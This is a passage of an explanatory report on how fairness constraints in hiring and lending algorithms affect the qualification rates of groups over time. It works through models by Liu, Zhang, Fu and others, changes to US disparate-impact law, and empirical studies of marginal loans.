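In a hypothetical example, an employer gives every applicant two tests and plots the results on a graph, with one test on each axis. The points for groups A and B form the same round cloud around the centre. The employer draws a straight line through the centre and accepts everyone on one side. One such line perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people in A. The line that does this for B is at an angle of 36 degrees to A's, perhaps because the second test matters more for people in B.

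If the employer uses A's line, it makes no mistakes about A but misjudges the people in B whose results fall between the two lines. Each side of a line covers 180 degrees and the lines are 36 degrees apart, so the employer rejects a fifth of B's qualified people and accepts a fifth of its unqualified ones. With acceptance worth 0.8, the return to qualifying is 0.8 in A and 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48 in B. If the employer uses a line halfway between the two, it misjudges 10% of each group, and the return is 0.64 in both.

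The table assumes that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the groups are the same size, and the employer gains 2 units from a qualified hire and loses 1 on an unqualified one.

| | A's line for all | Halfway line for all | B's line for all | Each group's own line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's qualification rate | 80% | 64% | 48% | 80% |
| B's qualification rate | 48% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| Employer's gain per 100 applicants from each group | 226 | 223 | 226 | 320 |
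| Stable? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The halfway line doesn't last because a small difference in how many people qualify gives the employer a reason to move it. When 64 out of 100 people in each group are qualified, each additional percentage point of errors costs the employer 1.64 units: 1.28 from rejecting qualified people and 0.36 from accepting unqualified ones. The cost is the same in both groups, so the employer has no reason to prefer one line to another between A's and B's. If 65 people in A happen to qualify one year, a point of errors costs 1.65 units in A and 1.64 in B. The employer then gains a little from every degree it turns the line towards A's, so it turns it all the way. The next year, 80% of A and 48% of B qualify. Errors about A now cost much more than errors about B, so the employer keeps A's line.

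If B had been one person ahead instead, B would have become the favoured group. The two groups are equally hard to judge and find it equally hard to qualify. A's line and the halfway line both produce 128 qualified people in every 200 applicants, but the employer earns slightly more when the groups are unequal, so it has no financial reason to restore the balance.

This result holds only if the employer gains more from a qualified hire than it loses on an unqualified one. If the loss is larger, the employer cares most about avoiding unqualified people, and the group that is behind has more of them, so the employer switches to that group's line. The groups then trade places every year, one at 80% and the other at 48%. They are equal on average over two years but 32 points apart in any single year.

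A single test can cause the same problem if a given score means different things in the two groups. In an example from Liu and colleagues, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people are qualified if they score above 0.4 in A or above 0.8 in B. Acceptance is worth 0.6. If the employer sets the standard at 0.4 for everyone, 60% of A qualifies but only 30% of B, because half of B's unqualified people get in anyway. If it sets the standard at 0.8, 60% of B qualifies but only 20% of A, because the employer rejects two-thirds of A's qualified people. So a shared standard can discourage one group by being too lenient or the other by being too strict. Both outcomes are stable. A standard of about 0.57 would lead 43% of each group to qualify, but that outcome is unstable.

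Suppose the groups are the same size and the employer's gain and loss are both 1 unit. The employer then earns about 67 units per 100 applicants from each group with the strict standard and 55 with the lenient one. But only 80 in every 200 people are qualified under the strict standard, compared with 90 under the lenient one. An employer choosing between the two equilibria by profit would pick the strict one, which has fewer qualified people and a larger gap between the groups.

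Unequal costs make a shared rule worse for the group with higher costs. Suppose B's costs in the two-test example run from 0 to 2. At most 40% of B would then qualify, even under B's line, while at least 48% of A would qualify under either line. A always has the higher qualification rate, so the employer always settles on A's line, and B's rate falls to 24%. Liu and colleagues proved that if the difference in costs is large enough, the shared rule has no stable equilibrium that suits the disadvantaged group, although subsidizing that group's costs can create one.

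### How separate rules help, and how they trap a group

In the two-test example, a person whose results fall between the lines is qualified if they belong to one group and unqualified if they belong to the other. No rule that ignores group membership can classify both people correctly. If the employer uses each group's own line instead, 80% of each group qualifies, and the employer's gain rises from 226 units to 320. Liu and colleagues proved that whenever each group can be tested perfectly, separate rules leave no group less qualified than it would be in any equilibrium with a shared rule. If no shared rule is perfect for everyone, at least one group becomes more qualified.

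The proof assumes that tests are perfect within each group. When they aren't, the best rule for a group depends on how many of its members are qualified, so the group can have several equilibria. Separate rules can then keep a group at an equilibrium with a lower qualification rate. In the original three-result example, B stayed at its lower rate while employers judged it by its own record, and caught up once they had to apply the rule that suited A to everyone.

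More data on each applicant may not free a group from this trap. Liu and colleagues showed that several equilibria can exist with any number of features, as long as the features never show with certainty whether someone is qualified. More data helps if it makes the test nearly perfect, since a group can then reach a high qualification rate from almost any starting point. The case for separate rules is therefore strongest when the groups' records mean very different things but each group's records are reliable, and weakest when the records are unreliable and one group starts far behind.

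Credit scores are a good example of unreliable records. Liu and colleagues' 2019 simulations used 301,536 American scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had published as totals by race. The scores of people who repaid their debts overlapped heavily with those of people who defaulted. In the simulations, people could invest in their ability to repay, and a lender retrained its rule on the results. When the costs of investing were spread evenly, separate rules raised the qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers. No group's rate changed by as much as 3 percentage points.

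The effects were much larger in a second simulation, which included only Asian and Hispanic borrowers and bunched their costs around two values. If the initial qualification rate was very low or very high, separate rules left one of the two groups much less qualified than a shared rule did. Liu's team chose these costs to create several equilibria, so the result shows that a severe trap is possible but not that it is common. They also warn against treating the simulations as policy advice. Real borrowers can default because of an economic shock, regardless of any earlier investment.

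More recent work on real mortgage data also finds that a shared rule can hide differences between groups. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, calculated the smallest financial changes that rejected applicants would need to make to get a loan. Rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even when the model met standard parity criteria. Adding a penalty for this gap during training cut it by more than half, with modest changes to the predictions. The model still didn't use applicants' sex to score them, so a lender may be able to make a shared rule fairer without replacing it with two. However, Fang and colleagues measured only how far people were from approval, and didn't observe whether anyone made the changes or became more likely to repay.

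### Why a constraint can make accuracy less profitable

These arguments take the accuracy of the test as given, but accuracy depends partly on how much a firm spends on it. *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022) models a firm that decides how much to spend on a better predictor. It compares a single standard for everyone with equal opportunity, which the firm meets by setting a lower standard for B. The model assumes that the same spending improves the score more for A than for B. As some evidence for this, the paper reports that on 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, the best of several algorithms predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women.

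The numbers below come from their formulas, assuming that half of each group is qualified, that the firm gains 1 unit from each qualified person and loses 1.2 units on each unqualified one, and that spending separates qualified from unqualified people twice as fast in group A as in group B.

| | Single standard | Equal opportunity, same accuracy | Equal opportunity, firm cuts spending |
|---|---|---|---|
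| Qualified people accepted in A | 67% | 67% | 38% |
| Qualified people accepted in B | 50% | 67% | 38% |
| Unqualified people accepted in A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unqualified people accepted in B | 25% | 42% | 22% |

If the firm's accuracy didn't change, equal opportunity would help B's qualified applicants, as its supporters expect. But the constraint makes accuracy less valuable to the firm. A better score lets the firm accept more of A's qualified people, but the firm must then accept the same share of B's. Because the score is worse at separating qualified from unqualified people in B, the firm must also accept more unqualified people from that group. It therefore spends less on accuracy and becomes more cautious. Qualified people in the two groups end up with equal chances of being accepted, but lower chances than either group had before.

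Fu and colleagues proved that the firm never spends more under equal opportunity, or under any other constraint that lowers B's standard relative to A's, than it does under a single standard. Qualified people in B lose only if hiring from B is risky enough. If an unqualified hire cost 1.05 units instead of 1.2, and the firm again chose the same accuracy under a single standard, equal opportunity would raise the share of B's qualified people who are hired from 50% to 57%.

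The model holds people's qualifications fixed, but the table indicates that both groups would have less reason to qualify. The difference between the true and false positive rates falls from 67 points to 38 in A and from 25 to 16 in B. Fu and colleagues did consider the possibility that the constraint makes B as qualified as A, and found that the firm would still spend less on accuracy.

The paper assumes that the firm has a single budget that improves the score for both groups, so it cannot buy better data about B alone. This favours the paper's conclusion, because a firm that could buy such data could also meet the constraint by narrowing the difference in accuracy that makes the constraint expensive. The paper also doesn't measure how any real firm changed its spending.

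### What happens when the institution may not use group membership

Banning an institution from using group membership does not remove its reasons for wanting more people from group B. The institution may pursue the same goal through proxies, which are features more common in one group than the other, such as living in a particular neighbourhood.

Suppose that a college uses the earlier test, with scores from 0 to 1 and a standard of 0.5, and that 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified. The college then accepts 50% of A and 40% of B. If it wants to accept 45% of B and can use group membership, it lowers B's standard to 0.45. If a place is worth 1, the expected return to qualifying for a member of B falls only from 0.50 to 0.495.

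If the college cannot use group membership, it could favour a poor district where half of B and a tenth of A live. To accept 45% of B overall, it would have to lower the district's standard to 0.40. This would help the people in A who live there but not the half of B who live elsewhere. If the college has no useful proxy, it can make the score matter less. Deciding half of all applications by lottery would cut the gap in selection rates from 10 points to 5, but also halve the return to qualifying for everyone, to 0.25.

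In *Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2003) modeled applicants who compete for places and choose how much effort to make. They found that affirmative action policies that ignore race can make selection significantly less efficient than policies that use it. Using data on students at several selective colleges, they estimated that the short-run efficiency loss was four to five times as large when policies ignored race. The changes that California's selective campuses made to their admissions criteria after the state banned the use of race are consistent with this account.

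A ban on using group membership may also fail to produce a single rule. If applicants' addresses, schools and work histories reveal their group well enough, a flexible model can in effect learn a separate rule for each group, and group B's own record could still trap it.

### What US law allows

American law limits employers' choice between one rule and separate rules. Fu and colleagues read current anti-discrimination law as prohibiting the explicit use of group membership, whether to make predictions or to set thresholds. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bans different cut-off scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot legally adopt the separate standards that would help B in the two-test example, or those that keep B at a disadvantage in Coate and Loury's model.

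A shared rule can also be illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, allows claims of disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity. In June 2026, the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that this opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. People can still bring private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

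The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on how employers should check their selection procedures. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. In July, the National Law Review noted that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. On June 30 the EEOC also withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that this does not overturn the Supreme Court's earlier decisions on such plans, *Weber* and *Johnson*.

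The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, after the Supreme Court had already ruled out explicit racial preferences in college admissions. The department now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the harm is intentional, ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

These changes may affect how closely employers examine their own software. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias. An employer that stopped testing could retrain a shared model for years without noticing that the model had learned the rule that suits A.

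## Can being accepted under a constraint leave people worse off?

Most of the examples so far assumed that being hired and failing does no lasting harm. Defaulting on a loan does lasting harm because it makes borrowing again harder, and Liu and colleagues built their 2018 model of delayed impact around this harm. In the model, a lender accepts or rejects applicants by credit score, borrowers repay or default, and their scores change. Liu and colleagues compare each group's average score before and after this single round. Applicants in the model don't choose whether to become qualified.

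### When a loan helps the borrower

In the paper's simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. Someone who repays with probability *p* can therefore expect a change of

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. The lender has its own break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, its expected gain is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above four-fifths.

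A loan to someone with more than an 80% chance of repaying benefits both the borrower and the lender on average. Between 67% and 80%, the borrower gains on average but the lender loses, and below 67% both lose.

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan a lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. They reason that the lender is always the more cautious side because it can lose the whole amount lent but earns only the interest. Under this assumption, they prove that a lender that simply maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score.

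### The outcome curve

The paper's main tool is the outcome curve, which plots the average change in a group's scores against the group's selection rate. Suppose that repayment chances in group B are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the lender accepts the safest applicants first. If it accepts a share *s* of the group, the last person accepted has a repayment chance of 1 − *s*. Averaged over everyone in B, with no change for those rejected, scores rise by

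75*s* − 112.5*s*².

| B's selection rate | Repayment chance of the last person accepted | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | 80% | +10.5 |
| 33% (best for B's average) | 67% | +12.5 |
| 47% | 53% | +10.5 |
| 67% | 33% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | −12.0 |

Liu and colleagues call a positive change improvement, a zero change stagnation, and a negative change decline, also called active harm. They call it relative harm when a group does worse than it would under a lender that only maximizes profit. In this example, relative harm begins at a selection rate of 47% and active harm at 67%.

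A group can gain on average while some of its members are harmed. Once the selection rate passes 33%, each additional borrower can expect to lose points, but safer borrowers gain enough to keep the group's average change positive until the rate reaches 67%.

### Where the constraints land on the curve

Now add a group A whose repayment chances are spread evenly from 75% to 100%. Without a constraint, the lender accepts 80% of A and 20% of B. If A makes up a share *a* of applicants, the most profitable common selection rate *s* under demographic parity satisfies

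*a*(1 − 1.25*s*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − 5*s*) = 0,

where the brackets contain the lender's expected gain on the next loan in A and in B. The table compares this rate with the lender's best choice under equal opportunity (equal true positive rates).

| Group A's share of applicants | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's selection rate under demographic parity | 32% | 50% | 70% |
| Average change in B's scores | +12.5 | +9.4 | −2.3 |
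| B's selection rate under equal opportunity | 31% | 41% | 51% |
| Average change in B's scores | +12.4 | +11.8 | +8.8 |

Without a constraint, group B's scores rise by 10.5 points on average. Both constraints produce a larger rise when the groups are the same size, but they do worse when B is only a twentieth of applicants, and demographic parity then lowers B's average score. As in the patronizing equilibrium, the lender would rather make a few bad loans in B than turn away many good customers in A.

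Liu and colleagues proved that either constraint can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. If lending to B at A's unconstrained rate would lower B's average score, demographic parity causes decline whenever B is a small enough share of applicants. Equal opportunity can also cause decline by approving too many B applicants, but it often approves fewer than demographic parity does. For example, suppose B's score distribution is the same as A's but shifted down by a fixed amount, and lending to everyone above B's average would raise that average. Then for some group sizes demographic parity causes decline while equal opportunity causes improvement. The researchers also found cases where the ranking is reversed, so neither constraint is always safer.

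Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose a fifth of B has a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance, while half of A has a 90% chance and the other half 70%. An unconstrained lender accepts 20% of B and 50% of A. These loans reach 70% of the people in B who would repay but only 56% of those in A, because people who would repay are easier to identify in B. If the groups are the same size, the cheapest way to equalize the two figures is to turn away a fifth of the people in B with a 95% chance of repaying. B's selection rate then falls to 16%, and its average gain falls from 12.8 points to 10.2. Demographic parity can't reduce lending to B as long as B starts with the lower selection rate.

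The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates how likely members of B are to repay. In the first example, a lender that underestimates each member's chance of repaying by 10 percentage points will accept only 10% of the group, for an average gain of 6.4 points. Any selection rate between 10% and 57% would then give B a higher average gain, compared with 20% to 47% when the lender's estimates were accurate.

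Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing selection rates to improve scores directly. The lender would raise B's selection rate towards 33%, stopping earlier if lost profit reached an agreed limit. Reaching 33% would cut its profit on B from 10 units per 100 applicants to 5.6. This approach requires an accurate forecast of how loans change scores, as does any claim that a parity rule will help.

### The 2018 simulation

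Liu and coauthors tested these results on American credit scores from 2003. Black borrowers made up 18% of the simulated population and white borrowers the rest. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repayment, demographic parity led it to make so many loans to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximization changed that average by about the same amount, and neither lowered it.

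When a default cost the lender ten times what a repayment earned, the lender required a 91% chance of repayment. None of the policies then lent enough to cause a decline. A cautious lender turns down many people whom a loan would help, so a constraint can expand lending further before it does harm.

The scores and repayment rates came from real people, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 were assumptions. Whether demographic parity harmed Black borrowers in the simulation depended on those two numbers and on the lender's costs.

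### What rejection costs

The model also assumes that rejection leaves a person's score unchanged on average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score slightly, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Fang and colleagues point out that a refusal may also deprive people of the money they need to become more creditworthy.

If rejection has a cost, acceptance leaves a person better off than rejection when

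*p* > (loss from failure − loss from rejection) ÷ (gain from success + loss from failure).

If every rejected applicant loses 50 points, the required repayment chance drops from 67% to 44%. This loss also changes which policy is better for B in the harshest case in the table, where A made up 95% of applicants. Without the loss, demographic parity lowered B's average score by 2.3 points, while the unconstrained lender raised it by 10.5. With it, B's average falls by 17.5 points under demographic parity and by 29.5 under the unconstrained lender.

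In some settings, people who are accepted and then fail do at least as well as they would have if rejected. For example, a treatment that doesn't work may leave a patient no worse off than before, while an untreated patient's illness gets worse. In these settings, accepting more people can't harm them, though the places or the money might do more good elsewhere.

### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

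In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), Valdrighi and colleagues adapt the 2018 model to ask when a fairer policy would also serve the lender better. They give fairness a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and find the policy that minimizes

(1 − *w*) × lender's loss + *w* × unfairness

on the original population. They then apply each policy once, let scores change, and compare how the policies perform on the populations they have produced. A policy beats another if it is at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

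In a simple example, an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, which is exactly the lender's break-even point, so a first loan has an expected gain of zero. Repaying raises this chance to 90%, and after a default the lender refuses to lend to them again. If the borrower repays, a second loan has an expected gain of 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 units, so accepting the applicant is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units in the second round. If the lender rejects them, their chance stays at 80%, and lending to them next time is still worth nothing. A lender that considers only the first round has no reason to prefer acceptance.

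The same argument applies to people slightly below the break-even point, who are the first to benefit when fairness gets some weight. Valdrighi and colleagues judge each policy only by its second-round results, which leaves out the lender's first-round losses on these people. In this example, a lender that counted both rounds equally would still gain overall from lending to anyone with more than about a 76% chance of repaying.

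How much follows from this depends on the definition of fairness. The paper's Rawlsian version, after the philosopher John Rawls, measures unfairness by how badly the worse-off group does, for example by its rejection rate. Giving this measure more weight never raises the standard for either group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if B's applicants at the break-even point would end up less costly to the lender when accepted than when rejected, some fairer policy is better even for the lender than every policy with a fairness weight below a certain level, including one that ignores fairness.

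The egalitarian version measures the gap between the groups, which the lender can also close by rejecting more people from A. The lender then loses customers in A who would have become more profitable after repaying. The result therefore holds only if the lender's gain on B outweighs its loss on A. B also must not overtake A after scores change, since that would open a gap in the other direction.

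Valdrighi and colleagues tested both versions on the 2003 credit scores, with 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white. The lender lost 5 units on a default and gained 1 on a repayment. A default lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered it by 50. The table shows the Rawlsian results for three rewards for repaying. With no weight on fairness, Black applicants needed a score of about 655 to be accepted.

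| Points gained by repaying | 37.5 | 75 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment chance above which a loan beats rejection for the borrower | 53% | 44% | 33% |
| Fairness weight below which a fairer policy is better | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Standard for Black applicants at that weight | 620 | 580 | 550 |

The standard for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases. The more a borrower gains by repaying, the further the lender can lower the standard for Black applicants before the policy stops being beneficial in the second round.

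The egalitarian version had a different result. When applicants gained 75 points for repaying, it raised the standard for white applicants from about 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approached 0.4. Because a large majority of applicants were white, the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and its second-round results were best with no weight on fairness.

The 50-point penalty for rejection makes loans look better for borrowers than they did in the 2018 simulation, but it doesn't explain why the fairer policy is profitable. This lender counts gains and losses only on the people it accepts, so a rejected applicant's falling score doesn't reduce its profit. The two papers are compatible because a small reduction in B's standard can help both the lender and borrowers, while demographic parity may require a reduction large enough to hurt both.

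### When the lender gains because borrowers decline

Valdrighi and colleagues warn about judging a policy by its wrong decisions, and their warning applies to a lender that counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as a mistake.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a 45% chance of repaying a loan. If the lender rejects them all and they apply again, rejecting them a second time produces 45 mistakes, because 45 of them would have repaid. Suppose instead that the lender accepts them all the first time, and that a default lowers a person's chance of repaying to 20% while a repayment leaves it unchanged. In the second round, the lender rejects the 55 people who defaulted, 11 of whom would have repaid, and accepts the other 45, about 25 of whom default. Second-round mistakes fall from 45 to 36, although the group's average chance of repaying has dropped from 45% to 31%.

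A lender that measured its profit would not make this error. If it gained as much from a repayment as it lost on a default, it would lose 4.5 units on the second round of loans, whereas it would lose nothing by rejecting everyone. The paper's simulation of an extreme case, in which scores could only fall, showed the same pattern. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less qualified and the lender's accuracy improved, but its net gain on accepted applicants never improved.

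A fairness measure can mislead in the same way. Suppose it defines unfairness as rejecting people who would have repaid, and that a rejection damages someone's prospects more than a default would. Raising the standard for group B can then improve the measure, because the people it rejects become less likely to repay and no longer count as wrongly rejected.

### What marginal loans do to real borrowers

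All these results depend on what happens to people whom a lender would normally reject by a narrow margin. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, measured this with an experiment at a South African lender that charged 200% a year on four-month loans. Loan officers marked some rejected applicants as marginal, and a computer randomly selected some of them for approval. The officers approved 53% of those selected. The typical loan was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income.

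Six to twelve months later, people whom the computer had told officers to approve were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those left rejected, and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in their household. They also had higher incomes. The loans may have helped people pay for transport or deal with emergencies that would otherwise have kept them from work. But measures of depression and stress were slightly worse overall.

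Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the lender's ordinary loans to new customers. The lender charged 47% of the loan in interest over the four months, so it would break even at a repayment rate of about 68% if defaulters paid nothing back and lending had no other costs. Karlan and Zinman estimated that the marginal loans made a profit, though a smaller one than ordinary loans.

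The loans had no detectable effect on credit scores up to 27 months later, but they made people about 7 percentage points more likely to have a score at all. The lender was more likely to approve applicants who had one. The 2018 model leaves out this benefit of a first loan because it assumes everyone starts with a score.

The officers chose which marginal applicants to accept and had a financial incentive to avoid bad risks. A lender that lowered a fixed threshold to comply with a fairness constraint would have to accept everyone above the new threshold, including people these officers turned away. The benefits of such a policy may therefore be smaller than those found in the experiment.

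*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, a British study by Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, found the opposite. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers usually repay within weeks. The study used records of nearly all such loans in 2012 and 2013 to compare first-time applicants who scored just above a lender's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups were almost identical except in their chances of getting a loan. The records also showed whether applicants rejected by one lender had borrowed from another.

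For two or three months after taking a payday loan, borrowers were slightly less likely to default on other debts or exceed their overdraft limits. Their finances then deteriorated, and between six and twelve months after the loan they were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on some other debt. Their credit scores fell by about 26 points more than they would have without the loan, although the researchers caution that British credit scores provide limited information. The harm appeared smaller among applicants with higher scores, but that comes from a less reliable comparison of people far from the cut-off. Britain capped the price of payday loans in 2015, so the effects may be different now.

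A loan can also lower a borrower's score without a default. In *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2023) found that taking a loan from one British high-cost lender reduced people's credit scores and their later access to bank credit, even though it did not change how well they repaid their debts. Other lenders apparently took the loan itself as a bad sign. The effect did not appear among people whom lenders already considered high-risk. An earlier version, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2017), also reported more defaults among average applicants. Gathergood and colleagues note that this lender had only about 2% of the market and offered unusually long loans, and that its data could not show whether rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere.

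In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) randomly approved loans for marginal small-business owners in Manila. They found no support for the usual claim that such credit increases profits, business size and household spending.

None of these studies tested a fairness constraint, and all the lenders served people on the edge of the credit market. But the studies do show that the effect of a marginal loan varies too much for a single figure like two-thirds to apply everywhere. They also cast doubt on the assumption that a lender is more cautious than its borrowers should be. A high price lets a lender profit from riskier loans while making those loans harder to repay. If a lender gained as much on a repayment as it lost on a default, it would accept half of group B in the first example without any constraint. B's average score is highest when the lender accepts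 33%, so any rule that made it lend to more of B would lower that average further.

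## Does acceptance encourage people to stay qualified?

In the lending model of the last section, a loan changed a borrower's score but not the chance of repayment attached to each score. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* notes that the 2020 model of Zhang and colleagues does the reverse, letting people gain or lose qualifications from one year to the next while holding fixed the scores that qualified and unqualified people tend to get.

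### Two opposite effects

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways acceptance can affect a person's later qualifications. In the leg-up effect, acceptance gives people resources or inspiration that help them become or remain qualified, as when a new employee learns on the job. In the lack-of-motivation effect, accepted people see less need to make an effort. Both effects can operate at once, and the result for the group depends on which is stronger.

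In the yearly rule for a group's qualification rate *q*, given at the start of the report, let *u* be the share of unqualified people who become qualified by next year, and *k* the share of qualified people who stay qualified. Each share is an average over the people the institution accepted and the people it rejected:

*u* = chance after rejection × (1 − false positive rate) + chance after acceptance × false positive rate.

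The formula for *k* is the same, with the true positive rate and the chances that apply to qualified people. The group stops changing when as many people gain qualifications each year as lose them, which happens at

long-run *q* = *u* ÷ (*u* + 1 − *k*).

Suppose a constraint makes an employer accept 40% of group B's unqualified members instead of 20%, and 80% of its qualified members instead of 60%. In the leg-up case, acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance of being qualified next year from 0.1 to 0.3, and a qualified person's chance from 0.6 to 0.8. In the lack-of-motivation case, acceptance lowers these chances from 0.3 to 0.1 and from 0.8 to 0.6.

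| | Before the constraint | Under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up: unqualified people who become qualified | 14% | 18% |
| Leg-up: qualified people who stay qualified | 72% | 76% |
| Leg-up: long-run qualification rate | 33% | 43% |
| Lack of motivation: unqualified people who become qualified | 26% | 22% |
| Lack of motivation: qualified people who stay qualified | 68% | 64% |
| Lack of motivation: long-run qualification rate | 45% | 38% |

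A qualified person is 40 percentage points more likely to be accepted than an unqualified person both before and after the constraint is imposed, so the constraint doesn't change the return to qualifying. Coate and Loury's model would therefore predict no change in investment. Here, the whole change comes from how acceptance affects people afterwards.

### When parity narrows the gap

The illustration holds acceptance rates fixed, but an institution normally adjusts its standard as a group changes. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the institution picks the most profitable standard each year without considering later years. Without a fairness constraint, it therefore sets a higher standard for the less qualified group, as in Coate and Loury's model. If acceptance helps people, that group gets less of the help. If acceptance leads people to make less effort, the higher standard keeps more of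 the group's members working.

This explains the paper's main theorem, which covers groups with the same score distributions but different chances of gaining or keeping qualifications. Wealthier applicants, for example, may be able to afford more tutoring after a rejection. Demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap in qualifications or leave it unchanged when the leg-up effect is stronger for both qualified and unqualified people. They widen the gap or leave it unchanged when lack of motivation is stronger for both. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other. If the groups became equally qualified, the constraint would no longer require different standards, and the disadvantaged group would fall behind again because its chances of gaining or keeping qualifications are lower.

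In a second theorem, the groups respond to decisions in the same way but differ in their scores. Qualified people get the same scores in both groups, but unqualified people in B tend to score lower than those in A. This makes B's unqualified members easier to recognize, so fewer of them are accepted and benefit from it. If the institution gains enough from accepting a qualified person relative to what it loses by accepting an unqualified one, equal opportunity narrows the gap without putting B ahead. Demographic parity either narrows the gap or puts B ahead.

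Zhang and colleagues ran the model with invented score distributions and randomly drawn chances. The table shows the gap in qualification rates, in percentage points, for one run of each kind.

| | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores, lack of motivation | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 |
| Same scores, leg-up | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Different scores, leg-up | 26.4 | 17.4 | 0.2 |

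Demographic parity had a larger effect than equal opportunity in all 18 reported runs with equal score distributions, whether the effect was good or bad. In the nine runs with different score distributions, demographic parity nearly closed the gap between the groups. Group B overtook group A in five of those nine runs, by less than a tenth of a point.

The theorems provide no general conclusion about mixed cases, such as a job that trains unqualified people but makes qualified ones complacent. In such cases, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The theorems also assume that the system has only one equilibrium, which rules out the self-confirming stereotypes of Coate and Loury's model.

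### How a constraint can create a gap

Groups sometimes become equally qualified without any constraint. Zhang and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity preserve this equality if the two groups' scores have the same distributions. If the distributions differ, a constraint that changes the standards makes the groups unequally qualified.

Suppose an employer's test is more accurate for group A than for group B. The employer accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in A, compared with 70% and 30% in B. In both groups, acceptance raises the chance of being qualified next year from 0.1 to 0.3 for an unqualified person and from 0.7 to 0.9 for a qualified person. The share of people who are qualified then settles at 50% in both groups.

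Equal opportunity rules out this policy because it accepts qualified people at a higher rate in A than in B. Say the employer complies by accepting 80% of qualified people in each group, which means accepting 5% of unqualified people in A and 40% in B. If it keeps to those rates, the qualified share falls to 44% in A and rises to 56% in B. The constraint has removed the gap in acceptance rates among qualified people but produced a 12-point gap in qualifications, because unqualified people in B are now much more likely than those in A to get the help that comes with a job.

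A partly enforced constraint can do harm even when the groups respond identically and the institution judges everyone correctly. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, study a regulator that fines an institution for the gap in selection rates between groups. They prove that the gap disappears without a fine if everyone has some chance of moving between any two levels of qualification.

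In their example, the groups are the same size and each person is worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution. Selecting someone worth −1 makes them more likely to fall to −2 and less likely to rise to +2. If the fine for unequal selection rates is small, the institution ignores it and the gap fades. A large fine makes the institution select equal shares of both groups every year. A medium fine makes it worth selecting B's −1 people but not its −2 people. Selection then holds back the people in B who were closest to qualifying, so the gap in selection rates grows and becomes permanent.

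Such cases may not be rare when the effects of selection are unknown. Montaseri and Gohari ran simulations that started from the grades of American law students, and drew the effects of selection at random. With a moderate fine, 7 of 20 runs ended with a larger gap than they began with. But if selection helps people and they move only one level at a time, the only state that can persist is one in which the groups are equally qualified, whatever the fine. Montaseri and Gohari did not prove that the groups always reach that state, but the groups reached it in all 100 simulations of this kind.

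### Simulated loans and simulated detention

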